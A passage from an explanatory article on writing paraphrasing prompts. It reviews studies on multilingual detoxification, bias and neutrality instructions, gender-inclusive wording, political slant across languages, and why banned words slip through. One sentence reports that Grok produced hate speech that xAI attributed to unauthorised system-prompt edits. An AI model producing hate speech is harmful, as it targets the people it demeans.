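| Amharic | 0.526 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| Tatar | 0.511 | 0.495 | 0.780 |
| Hinglish | 0.586 | 0.592 | 0.887 |

By this measure, a system prompt does about as well as training in most of these languages. It did worse on the original automatic scores, where the trained system led by 0.734 to 0.727 in English, but by 0.798 to 0.699 in German and 0.511 to 0.296 in Hinglish. Part of that lead is artificial, because the trained system produced three candidates for each sentence and Dang and D'Elia kept the one that scored best against the human rewrite. A developer with new text has no human rewrite to compare against. The judge has weaknesses too, since it placed the human rewrites in French far below those of both systems.

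Training doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of mT0, used a word list to mark offensive words in the input, and ran outputs that still looked toxic through the model again. The system's average joint score was 0.612. GPT-4, which the organisers prompted without examples as a baseline, averaged 0.637 on the nine languages with training pairs and 0.579 on the other six.

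Both approaches were weak in Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish, for which models have seen comparatively little text. The human scores in the table show that good rewrites were possible. Dang and D'Elia grouped the languages by available resources, and this grouping accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their system's scores. In a sample of 150 Amharic outputs, roughly 30 percent were ungrammatical or made no sense, even though Amharic had human training pairs.

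The organisers included a program that only deleted words on a list of offensive terms. On the automatic score, it beat prompted GPT-4 in Amharic, Tatar (0.573 to 0.468) and Hinglish, and narrowly in Arabic and Chinese. Deletion leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which protects the score for meaning. The method depends on its list, which according to Lai-Lopez and colleagues has 15,629 entries for Tatar but only 245 for Amharic. The Amharic result is probably due more to the poor quality of GPT-4's sentences than to the quality of the list.

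### Too little change, too much change

Dang and D'Elia found that their system, despite a rule about tone, sometimes changed too little. It replaced a sexist insult in French and an obscene one in Italian with the words for "idiots", which are milder but still insulting. In Spanish it repeatedly overlooked "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless". Regional slang like this is hard to cover with a general instruction, but a developer who knows the readership can list it in the prompt.

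The model could also change the wrong word. In one of the Spanish sentences, the writer complains that their "perra" got them out of bed to play and then went for her stuffed toy. "Perra" means a female dog but is also an insult to women. The model replaced it with "novia" (girlfriend) and left "vale pico" unchanged, so the paraphrase insults a person, while the original only complained about a pet.

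In the Hebrew test sentences, many of them about politics, the model sometimes removed legitimate political criticism along with the abuse and sometimes left veiled hostility untouched. A developer who paraphrases news comments would probably consider the first error worse, because it removes an opinion while the output looks clean.

Polite rewriting can replace the message altogether. Farid and colleagues illustrate detoxification with the sentence "You're so stupid, I can't believe anyone listens to you", which becomes "I think your idea might need more clarity". The rewrite removes the claim that nobody should listen to this person along with the insult, and adds a remark about an unclear idea. "I don't think people should listen to you" would be civil and much closer to the original. Their system instruction forbids such changes, since it tells the model not to add or remove anything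 besides toxic words.

It is harder to decide whether anger is part of the content. Dementieva and colleagues report that an LLM judge compared the 600 French sentences with their human rewrites and found content lost or not fully preserved in about 3 percent, and reduced emotional intensity in another 24 percent. A moderator wants that reduction, but it ruins the data for a researcher who studies how angry people are, so the prompt has to specify whether to keep strong feeling when removing the insult. "Replace insults with plain criticism of the same strength" is a clearer instruction than "be neutral", and a few example sentence pairs can show the model how much to leave unchanged.

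## What happens when the prompt says to avoid bias?

Some developers go beyond "be neutral" and tell the model to avoid bias, meaning a slant against a group of people or towards one side of a dispute. When paraphrasing, the model may have to avoid adding a slant, remove one that is already in the source text, or preserve one because researchers want to study it. The instruction "Avoid biased content" helps with the first task, only partly specifies the second and works against the third.

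Paraphrases used to audit language models routinely need to preserve the bias in the original question. One of the question templates that Buscemi and colleagues paraphrased yields "Are men better than women?", to which a fair model should answer no. A paraphraser told to avoid bias might soften this to "Are men and women equally capable?" The fair answer is now yes, but software that still scores "no" as the fair answer would count it as biased.

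| Source text (invented, except the last) | Purpose | Likely effect of "avoid biased content" |
|---|---|---|
| "The nurse finished the shift" | Editing | Helps, because it discourages "her shift" |
| "The reckless mayor finally admitted that the so-called reform had failed" | News digest | Removes "reckless", whether or not the editor wants to keep the writer's view |
| "Are men better than women?" | Bias test | Softens the question and spoils the test |

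The last column is a prediction based on the wording of the instruction. Researchers have apparently not compared the same paraphrasing prompt with and without such an instruction.

### Should a paraphrase correct its source?

The argument for faithful rewording is that a paraphrase stands in for somebody else's words. If the model deletes a prejudice, the author seems fairer than they are, and readers can't judge them for it. A moderator can't act on a slur that the software has removed, and a researcher who counts stereotypes in old newspapers would count too few. The model may also mistake an unwelcome opinion for a bias, as Dang and D'Elia's detoxification system did when it deleted legitimate political criticism from Hebrew sentences.

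The argument for correction is most convincing when the bias comes from a convention of the language. French and Polish writers often use masculine plurals for groups that include women. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) reviews experiments on how readers understand such forms. In one, people asked in German to name a celebrity in some field named a man more often when the question used the masculine form. In another, telling participants that the form was meant to cover everybody did not remove the effect. An author who writes "les lecteurs" about a mixed readership may therefore unintentionally mislead readers, and a paraphrase that corrects this is arguably closer to what the author meant.

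The disagreement is mostly about whether the biased element is part of the author's claim. "Women make poor engineers" is a claim, so a paraphrase that omits it changes the meaning. A masculine plural usually isn't a claim. Terms such as "climate alarmist" are harder to classify, because some writers choose them as an accusation and others pick them up from colleagues.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by specifying how the model should handle bias. For news, the system prompt might say "Add no judgement of a person or group that the source lacks, and attribute the judgements it contains to the author." For an audit, it might say "The text contains stereotypes on purpose. Keep them at full strength." Neither wording comes from a published test.

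### Rewording stereotypes on purpose

Buscemi and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt requires the model to keep the exact meaning but has no rule against bias. To choose a model, they compared paraphrases with their originals in English, Spanish and Catalan. The average embedding similarity was between 0.85 and 0.95, though this measure can miss small changes of meaning. They also measured how much the word sequences overlapped, and preferred low scores because these meant the wording had changed.

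They then tested four models from early 2025 in six languages, using one paraphrase of each translated question. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, passing around 75 percent of the tests. On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish, though translation errors could have lowered the scores outside English. The results don't show how paraphrasing affected the measured bias, because the audit has no matching run with unparaphrased questions. The software also discarded answers it couldn't interpret, including two thirds of Llama 3 405B's answers to the Spanish questions on sexism. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the paraphrases.

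Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared original and paraphrased questions in *Say It Another Way*. Their method, AUGMENT, used the English test set BBQ, in which a short story about two people from different groups is followed by a question about one of them. In the ambiguous stories, the correct answer is that the story doesn't give enough information. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reworded the stories under one of five rules: change the prepositions, use synonyms, switch between active and passive, make the style formal, or convert the text into African American English. The models received the rules and the story in the same text and had to leave the group names, which were in brackets, unchanged.

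Only the dialect prompt mentioned bias. It told the model to "avoid introducing cultural stereotypes or bias", to keep the text neutral and respectful, and to leave the meaning unchanged. The word "introducing" is useful because it limits the instruction to new stereotypes, so the paraphrase can keep the one being tested.

Human annotators first checked the paraphrases of 120 stories about gender. They accepted a paraphrase only if it followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural. The share of valid paraphrases ranged from 63.6 percent (the dialect) to 91.9 percent (formal style) for GPT-4o, and from 65.2 percent (prepositions) to 88.7 percent (formal style) for DeepSeek. Most of the invalid dialect paraphrases didn't follow the instruction, often because they changed too little. GPT-4o edited only 5.4 percent of the text on average. The prompt's line about stereotypes may have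 led it to change less, but DeepSeek edited 21.9 percent with the same prompt.

Chataigner and colleagues then filtered paraphrases of the full test set automatically, using scores for similarity and naturalness and checks on grammar or style. Where no paraphrase passed, they kept the original story. Nine small open models answered both versions. For the ambiguous stories, the bias score is

s = (1 − a) × (2b − 1)

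where a is the share of ambiguous questions that the model correctly leaves open. The other quantity, b, comes from stories that do contain the answer. It is the share of stereotyped answers among those in which the model picks one of the two people. A score of 0 means no preference for stereotypes. With invented values of 0.6 for both a and b, the score is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent.

Replacing words with synonyms shifted the score of Gemma 3 12B by as much as 8 percentage points. Switching the voice raised the scores of three other models by up to 2 points, while the scores of four models hardly moved with any of the changes. For some models, this supports the concern about audits that use a single wording. But part of the shift may come from bad paraphrases that the filters missed, such as one that changed "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful".

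### Gender-neutral wording in different languages

In English, a writer can often avoid gender by changing one noun, such as "spokesman" to "spokesperson", but in Polish every noun has a grammatical gender, and adjectives and verbs have to agree with it. Even "osoba" (person) is feminine, whoever it refers to. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) therefore uses the term "gender-inclusive" Polish rather than "gender-neutral".

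Their system prompt tells the model to act as an editor. The model has to identify the text's genre, find masculine forms that exclude women, replace them with forms suited to the genre, and correct the grammar of the words that depend on them. For example, "pacjenci" (patients) becomes "pacjenci i pacjentki", which names men and women. Official forms may use shorter spellings with an asterisk and a slash, such as "pracowni*ków/czek" for employees. The prompt forbids any other paraphrasing and any new text that these replacements don't require.

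Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, used nearly opposite rules for translating from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Their prompt also rules out masculine forms for mixed or unknown groups, but it forbids double forms like "pacjenci i pacjentki". The model should instead look for neutral synonyms, collective nouns or a different construction. In German, "pensioners" can become "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement). The Spanish noun "pensionistas" is the same for men and women, so the translator only had to avoid the masculine article "los" by writing "there are pensioners who ...".

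Doyen and Todirascu make French text gender-neutral by using collective nouns, turning "les lecteurs assidus" (avid readers) into "le lectorat assidu" (the avid readership). They argue that this is less contentious than spellings such as "professeur·e" because it uses only existing words and ordinary punctuation. But a collective noun can change what a sentence claims. Their dictionary offers "army", "battalion", "infantry" and "regiment" as replacements for "soldiers", so a report that soldiers looted a shop could become a report that the army did.

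All these rules also need exceptions for cases where the gender is known. A Polish text about the patients of a women's clinic should use only the feminine form, and one about an all-male group should keep the masculine. The model has to infer which case applies from context or world knowledge, because the grammar alone isn't enough.

Wróblewska and Żuk tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The user's message contained the passage and a short request, for example to remove harmful or exclusionary content, which is close to a bare "avoid bias". Precision and recall here compare the words that the model introduced with those that human editors introduced, and F1 combines the two. The results for Bielik-11B, a model specialised in Polish, were as follows, in percent:

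| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| System prompt in Polish | 1.57 | 10.46 | 2.74 |
| System prompt in English | 1.73 | 15.34 | 3.11 |
| Trained on 23,532 examples, no system prompt | 72.68 | 65.09 | 68.68 |

The detailed system prompt helped the model find more of the required forms, but at least 98 of every 100 words it introduced were absent from the editors' versions. The scoring ignored word order and treated different spellings of the double forms as equal, so differences in order or spelling can't explain the result. The model apparently kept rewording, or added text of its own, despite the ban. The editors changed only about 2 percent of the words in the underlying texts, so even moderate rewording elsewhere makes precision very low. The models are small, and the results may not apply much to the best models of late 2026.

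To find where the failure occurs, Savoldi and colleagues gave five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters 1,500 sentences per language. Half of the sentences specified a person's gender and half left it open. The models had to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it. The labels were mostly right, and so were the translations of gendered sentences. But after writing "neutral", the models often produced a gendered translation. GPT-4o judged the translations and agreed with human annotators on 92 percent of a sample.

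Adding a system line about the model's role and a list of strategies for neutral wording gave the best results, especially with larger models. Savoldi and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output of Qwen 2.5 72B. The label depended mainly on the definition of the task, while neutral translations depended more on the strategies and example translations. So a paraphrasing prompt may need to show what neutral wording looks like in the language concerned, as well as explain when it is appropriate.

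### Political balance in 16 languages

Political slant is harder to pinpoint than a gendered noun, because it can lie in the choice of arguments and people disagree about where the political middle is. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) avoided defining the middle themselves in *Clash of Languages*. They had 11 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport.

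For each combination of model, language and topic, which the study calls a cell, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten with no assigned side. One request was "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." The version with no assigned side replaced "supporting" with a word such as "about" or "regarding". Software converted the passages into embeddings, and a simple classifier learned to distinguish the cell's supporting passages from its opposing ones. The classifier then placed the remaining ten passages on a scale from −1 (like the opposing passages) to +1 (like the supporting passages). Their average, combined across three embedding models, is the cell's neutral point.

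A model's neutral point on a topic moved with the language. Language-related terms accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variance (the variation between cells), compared with 26 percent for the topic and 12 percent for everything related to the model. Switching the language therefore changes the neutral point more than switching the model does. The models also shared much of the pattern, as the average of ten models predicted the results of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

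No language leaned the same way on every topic. The gap between two languages could also shrink or reverse from one topic to another. A developer therefore can't correct the slant by adding one line to the prompt for each language.

The systematic part was only 12 percent of the total variance, so the language-related terms account for about 7 percent. The other 88 percent lay within the cells, between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the prompts, since the split stayed the same when they set the temperature to 0. "Wording" is broad here, since the ten prompts in a cell could ask for an editorial or a report, and for a focus on technology or on the economy. The researchers also estimate that the prompts can explain at most 45.3 percent of the variation within cells. Some of the rest may be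 noise, because the classifier's scores for single passages agreed only moderately with human ratings.

In a second analysis, an LLM judge compared 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against a position, and found that 14.5 percent of the pairs favoured one side. These pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60 to 75 percent of the pairs were even, compared with more than 82 percent on every other topic. The passages against a position also contained more hedging. The share of pairs rated even depends on the judge, and the most lenient of three judges put it at 97.2 percent, but all three found the imbalance in the same topics and in the same direction.

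These results apply only indirectly to paraphrasing, because the models wrote new passages, whereas a source text determines most of a paraphrase's content. The risk is greater when a system prompt includes an instruction to "add balance", because the model then has to supply its own arguments. The study also didn't test an instruction to be neutral or to avoid bias.

Another limit is that all 11 models received the same prompts, translated by Claude Opus 4.7. A badly chosen word in the Thai version would have affected every model and could look like an effect of Thai. To estimate this risk, Amayuelas and colleagues replaced the word that sets the stance with a synonym in the same language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by 0.085. Translation would have to matter considerably more than the choice between synonyms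 to explain the whole effect of language. Settling the question would require a second, independent set of translations.

### Who decides what is neutral?

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, treat the centre of the Political Compass Test as neutral and measure bias as distance from it. The test is a questionnaire that places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They tested models in 33 languages and altered the internal activations of two 7-billion-parameter models to push the answers towards the centre. This gives developers a clear target and the same measure for every language.

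Amayuelas and colleagues object that results on such a scale inherit its assumptions and its Western framing. The centre between two Western positions may not be the centre of a debate in Thailand or Egypt. Their own measure needs no outside scale because it places a passage between the two cases that the model itself has written. But if the model argues one case badly, as the uneven pairs suggest it sometimes does, a passage halfway between the two can still be unfair to that side.

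Developers also disagree about whether a neutral model should take a position at all. In the tests that Buscemi and colleagues used, any answer to a US political question that takes a side fails. Neumann and colleagues document that xAI's instructions for Grok of 12 July 2025 instead allowed politically incorrect responses if they were well substantiated. Three days later, xAI added that responses must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

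The reasoning behind such lines is that a model that avoids every contested statement will also withhold true ones, and that silence tends to favour the prevailing opinion. Critics can reply that the company that trained the model ultimately decides what counts as "well substantiated". That same month, Grok had produced hate speech, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. The incident shows how much a few lines can affect a model's output, but it doesn't settle which idea of fairness is right.

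Similar disagreements exist over gender. People who regard the masculine plural as the default may see "pacjenci i pacjentki" as a political statement, while Wróblewska and Żuk consider the masculine plural itself biased. Supporters of inclusive language also disagree with each other. Naming both men and women makes women visible but leaves out non-binary people, for whom Doyen and Todirascu consider neutral nouns more suitable. Wróblewska and Żuk left non-binary forms out of their data because Polish has no standard ones yet.

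Neumann and colleagues criticise companies for writing their own values into system prompts without checking them with users. In their survey of 109 people, freedom from bias was among the values that users most wanted system prompts to reflect. But users who want it may still expect different paraphrases. If a text calls a mayor reckless, one user may want the word left out to be fair to the mayor, while another may want it kept to be fair to the writer. "The mayor, whom the author calls reckless" is perhaps fairest to the reader, who learns of the accusation and who made it.

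## Why do forbidden phrases still appear?

A ban on a phrase such as "so-called" is easier to check than a rule about fairness, and recent models usually obey such bans. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, for short English texts on set topics. The models avoided a forbidden word in 98 percent of the texts when the ban was the only rule, and in about 87 percent when the prompt contained eight or more rules.

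Averaged over all prompts, the models avoided a forbidden word 90 percent of the time and included every required word 80 percent of the time. Tests in Indic languages suggest the same pattern. The models were much worse at avoiding a forbidden letter, succeeding just 47 percent of the time even when that was the only rule. This is probably because a letter occurs in thousands of tokens and a word in only a few. Some models replied that they couldn't avoid the letter, and their explanations contained it.

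An average over many banned words is a poor guide to how well a model will avoid any particular one, because a ban is harder to obey when the word is the obvious choice than when the model would hardly ever use it.

### The pull of a likely word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured this difference in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 2,500 prompts, each with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The user's message asked for exactly one English word. In the second condition, it also told the model not to use the natural answer. Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in total.

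The paper calls the probability of the forbidden word without the ban "semantic pressure", written P₀. The higher it was, the more often the ban failed:

| P₀ | Number of prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to these answers. If p is the probability that an answer breaks the ban, then

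p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.674 and p is about 6 percent. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and p is about 39 percent. Without the ban, the second word would appear in 90 percent of answers, so the ban prevents a little more than half of its appearances. The curve describes averages well but single prompts poorly. Some words with high pressure never slipped through, while others nearly always did.

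The model computes the probabilities for the next token in 28 successive layers, numbered 0 to 27. To find out where the ban fails, Rana estimated at each layer how probable the forbidden word would be if the computation stopped there. The probability stayed near zero through layer 21 in every condition, then rose steeply. For words with high pressure, it ended at 0.93 or 0.94 without the ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.22 for the prompts where the model obeyed and at 0.86 for those where it failed.

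In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, including the ban, and the feed-forward network then processes the information at the current position. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's raw score, from which its probability is calculated, and the feed-forward network raised it. Where the ban failed, the feed-forward network raised the score more (by 12.4, compared with 9.7 where the ban held) and attention lowered it less (by 0.8, compared with 1.2). Some difference between the groups is inevitable, because Rana counted a prompt as a failure when the model's top answer contained the word.

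An intervention gave firmer evidence. For 250 prompts, Rana ran the model with the ban but replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the ban. Replacing the state in early layers changed nothing. In late layers, it raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 where the model had obeyed, so those layers carry the effect of the ban. Where the model had failed to obey, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had apparently made the word more likely in those cases.

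### Does naming a word make it more likely?

Guides to prompt writing often warn against naming an unwanted word, on the theory that mentioning it makes the model more likely to use it, an effect called priming. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who struggle not to think of a white bear when told not to.

In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of the 624 prompts that failed and in 13 percent of the 1,876 that succeeded. About 41 percent of the prompts with a raised probability failed, compared with about 22 percent of the rest. Priming is therefore a real risk, but it doesn't explain most failures. In 40 percent of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining 33 percent it made little difference.

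Another possible sign of priming did not distinguish failures from successes. The model's attention was higher on the forbidden word than on the words "Do not" in 90 percent of the failures and 93 percent of the successes. The first version of the paper did not check whether its signs of failure also appeared in the successes. Rana has since corrected this and several other errors and rerun all the experiments.

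Priming matters most for words that the model was unlikely to use. In the group with the lowest pressure, the ban reduced the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in 942 prompts and increased it by 0.41 in the other 62, so the bans had almost no effect on average. If this holds for paraphrasing, banning a long list of phrases that rarely occur would bring little benefit and some risk.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for priming in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models a topic and the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of X. They report that the ban made X more likely, especially when that text was about the same topic. A paraphrasing prompt has a similar layout, with the ban in the system prompt and a related source text after it.

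But the main measure compares the banned word's probability after a given amount of text with its probability after the longest texts. A high value may show only that models are more likely to repeat recently mentioned words, banned or not. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, were also not trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no such effect.

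*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the prompt told the model to suppress remained detectable in the model's internal state. It was far more detectable than a concept the prompt never mentioned, but less detectable than one the prompt mentioned without a ban. This is consistent with partial suppression, and the experiments found no general rebound.

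Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, as in "Do not mention any cities", but did not test this. A category can forbid too much. To keep "so-called" out of the output, a developer could describe what to write instead, for example "If the writer doubts that a term is accurate, say so in a separate clause."

### Why paraphrasing is a hard case

None of these experiments tested paraphrasing, so we have to infer its difficulty. The banned phrase often appears in the source text, as "so-called" does in the sentence about the mayor, so the model has just read it where the paraphrase needs something with the same meaning. Models also sometimes keep most of the original wording, as GPT-4o did in the dialect test by Chataigner and colleagues. Both factors should raise P₀ and therefore the risk that the phrase stays in the paraphrase.

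Bans may be easier to follow in paraphrasing than in Rana's prompts. Those prompts each had one correct answer, so a model that avoided "Paris" had to give a wrong or strange one. A paraphrase can usually replace "so-called" with "supposed". "Reform" is harder to replace, because "change" is vaguer and "improvement" adds praise. The risk that a banned phrase will appear is probably highest for technical terms, names and fixed expressions, where the ban conflicts with the rule to keep the meaning.

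A developer can estimate the pressure by running the paraphrasing prompt without the ban on a sample of texts. Suppose "so-called" remains in 70 of 100 paraphrases. P₀ is then about 0.7, and Rana's curve gives a failure rate of 27 percent. The exact rate won't apply to another model and task, but the phrases may still rank in the same order of risk.

Habit, like a source text, can lead a model to use something the prompt forbids. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave Claude Opus programming tasks with bans on common tools. The model broke a ban on "urllib", a standard Python package for web addresses, in all nine programs where it applied. It wrote the network connection without the package, as instructed, but used a related component, "urllib.parse", to split the addresses into parts. In other tasks, it never broke the bans on Python's logging and pathlib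 modules. The ban on urllib may also have been too broad, since it covered a whole family of tools.

Tang also compared rules written as short tags, such as "[!D]NO DND LIB", with rules written as full sentences. In 247 runs of a larger experiment with several models, compliance was almost the same, at 97.2 percent of the rules with tags and 97.0 percent with full sentences. Rewording a ban may therefore help less than choosing which words to ban, though the evidence comes from code.

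### What obedience costs

A model can obey a ban and still produce worse text. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small bans to 40 questions, such as how vaccines work. They banned, for example, commas, colons, the word "the" or a group of linking words ("however", "therefore", "moreover", "furthermore" and "additionally"). Each ban came after the question in the user's message.

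Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models with reported compliance rates, followed their instructions 94 and 96 percent of the time on average, respectively. The main exception was the ban on colons, which Llama followed in only 66 percent of its answers because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

GPT-4o then compared answers with and without a ban and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The bans lowered the ratings for all seven models, by between 17 percent (Mistral 7B) and 48 percent (Qwen 2.5 7B). The ban on linking words, which most resembles a list of forbidden phrases, lowered these two models' ratings by 16 and 37 percent. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, found drops of a similar size. In a smaller check, the restricted answers contained only about half of the facts in the unrestricted ones.

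These models evidently could write full answers without the banned words. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer ten questions freely and then rewrite each answer under the ban, with an instruction to keep it comprehensive. Qwen's explanation of vaccines, for example, had 402 words without a ban, 55 when the question came with a ban on "the", and 323 when the model first answered freely and then rewrote. On average, answers written under the ban from the start were 49 percent as long as the unrestricted ones for Llama, 52 percent for Mistral and 13 percent for Qwen. Rewritten answers were 96, 91 and 59 percent as long.

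The rewriting step is the most relevant part of the study because it is a paraphrase with a ban. A model that paraphrases should lose less content than one that answers questions, because the source text supplies it. But Qwen kept only 40 percent of the length when it rewrote without commas. The models were also small and fairly old, and a text can lose facts without getting shorter.

A developer who reads only the output may not notice the loss. When GPT-4o-mini graded Llama's answers one at a time, the bans seemed to lower their quality by 3.5 percent. When it compared both versions side by side, its ratings of thoroughness fell by 23 percent. The corresponding check for a paraphrase is to compare it with the source text.

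### Blocking words during generation

Unlike a prompt, constrained decoding can reduce the probability of a banned word to zero. Developers also use it to enforce an output format. Blocking a word this way works well if the word is a single token, but most phrases consist of several, and the software has to act before it is clear which phrase the model will generate.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". If the software blocks "cat", it also blocks every other word that starts with this token. Similarly, a ban on "so-called" could remove "so" from the whole text. With 8,000 banned patterns, this method lowered an LLM judge's quality score for stories by the open model Gemma 3 12B from 68 to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive and partly incoherent.

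Their own program, the Antislop sampler, waits until the complete phrase has appeared. It then

1. goes back to the first token of the phrase,
2. lowers the probability of that token at that position, and
3. lets the model continue from there with a new choice.

The model can still use the word "so" everywhere else. The sampler can also search for patterns with variable parts, such as "It's not X, it's Y". It removed all the banned patterns from Gemma's stories without lowering their quality.

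The strength of the ban is adjustable. If p is the token's original probability and s a setting between 0 and 1, the new value is

p × 10^(−10s)

At s = 1, the token practically disappears. Lower values give a "soft ban", which still permits a phrase when nothing else fits. In the example by Paech and colleagues, "tapestry" is on the list, but a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the token "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely token, "Mural", has only 0.0005. Setting s = 0.2 lowers the value for "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the value for "Mural". Another setting excludes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, so only "Tapestry" remains. With s = 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001 and "Mural" would become the more likely choice.

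This leniency could be a drawback for paraphrasing, because a phrase in the source text may be as probable as "Tapestry" is here, and a soft ban would then let it through. A developer who wants "so-called" gone from every paraphrase needs a setting close to 1 and has to accept an occasional awkward sentence.

Because the sampler goes back and tries again, it slowed generation by 69 percent with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000, though a typical list for paraphrasing would be far shorter. The sampler also needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, which not every commercial service provides. As a faster alternative, Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid the patterns. This removed 83 to 92 percent of them and left the quality of the writing almost unchanged.

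### Three kinds of ban in a game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used the game Taboo in Italian to compare prompting with deeper interventions. In Taboo, a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card, and others try to guess it. This resembles paraphrasing with banned phrases, because the forbidden words are the most natural ones for the meaning. The study used 194 cards and two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. It tested gpt-oss-20b with and without a reasoning phase, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

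In the first method, the user's message listed the forbidden words and banned all words with the same root. In the second, the software blocked words during generation, either by excluding tokens in advance or by checking each finished word and going back if it was forbidden. The third method left the forbidden words out of the prompt and altered Gemma's internal state instead. A separate tool identified the internal feature most active for each forbidden word, and the software pushed the model's state away from these features at every step.

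The table gives the percentage of valid descriptions, meaning those that don't contain a forbidden word, a related form, or the word the others have to guess.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Finished words checked | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
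| Internal state altered | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Prompting did well, particularly with reasoning. Blocking let almost none of the forbidden words through. Its results look worse than prompting's in the last column, but nearly all of its failures were descriptions that gave away the word to be guessed, which neither the prompt nor the software had forbidden. Paraphrasing involves no secret word, so blocking would probably work better than prompting there.

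Human players guessed the word from 38 percent of the descriptions written with blocking, 31 percent of those written with an altered internal state and 23 percent of those written with a prompt. These differences are uncertain because the test had only eight players and 80 cards. Candussio and colleagues suspect that a ban in the prompt makes the model too cautious and vague, while blocking forces it to find a more precise expression. About 6 percent of the descriptions written with blocking slipped into another language, as did 45 percent of those written with an altered internal state. The prompt didn't have this side effect.

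### Inflected forms, compounds and spellings

The Taboo cards also show why a list of banned words needs more than dictionary forms. Without a ban, 52.1 percent of Gemma's descriptions contained a forbidden word exactly as printed on the card, and another 12.3 percent contained only a related form. The prompt reduced the first figure to 2.6 percent but the second only to 4.6 percent, although it explicitly banned words with the same root. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research on machine translation in which models got around bans by slightly changing the spelling or using closely related words.

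English hides this problem because its words have few forms. The phrase "so-called" never changes, but its equivalents in other languages do:

| Language | Banned phrase | Other inflected forms | Other spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | so-called | None | so called |
| German | sogenannt | sogenannte, sogenannter, sogenanntes, sogenannten, sogenanntem | so genannt, sog. |
| Italian | cosiddetto | cosiddetta, cosiddetti, cosiddette | così detto |
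| Polish | tak zwany | Ten more, such as "tak zwana" and "tak zwanego" | tzw. |

A search for the German entry as a whole word misses all five inflected forms. A search for the same letters anywhere in the text finds them, but still misses the abbreviation "sog.", which is common in newspapers. In Italian, this search also fails, because the ending replaces the final "o". Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a list written in one alphabet misses words written in the other. In Turkish, the capital of "i" is "İ", so a program that ignores case by English rules can overlook a banned word beginning with "i" at the start of a sentence.

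Compound words make it hard to decide how much to forbid. A German developer who bans "Reform" probably also wants to exclude "Rentenreform" (pension reform), which a search for whole words doesn't find. But a search for those letters anywhere in a word would also reject "Reformhaus" (health-food shop).

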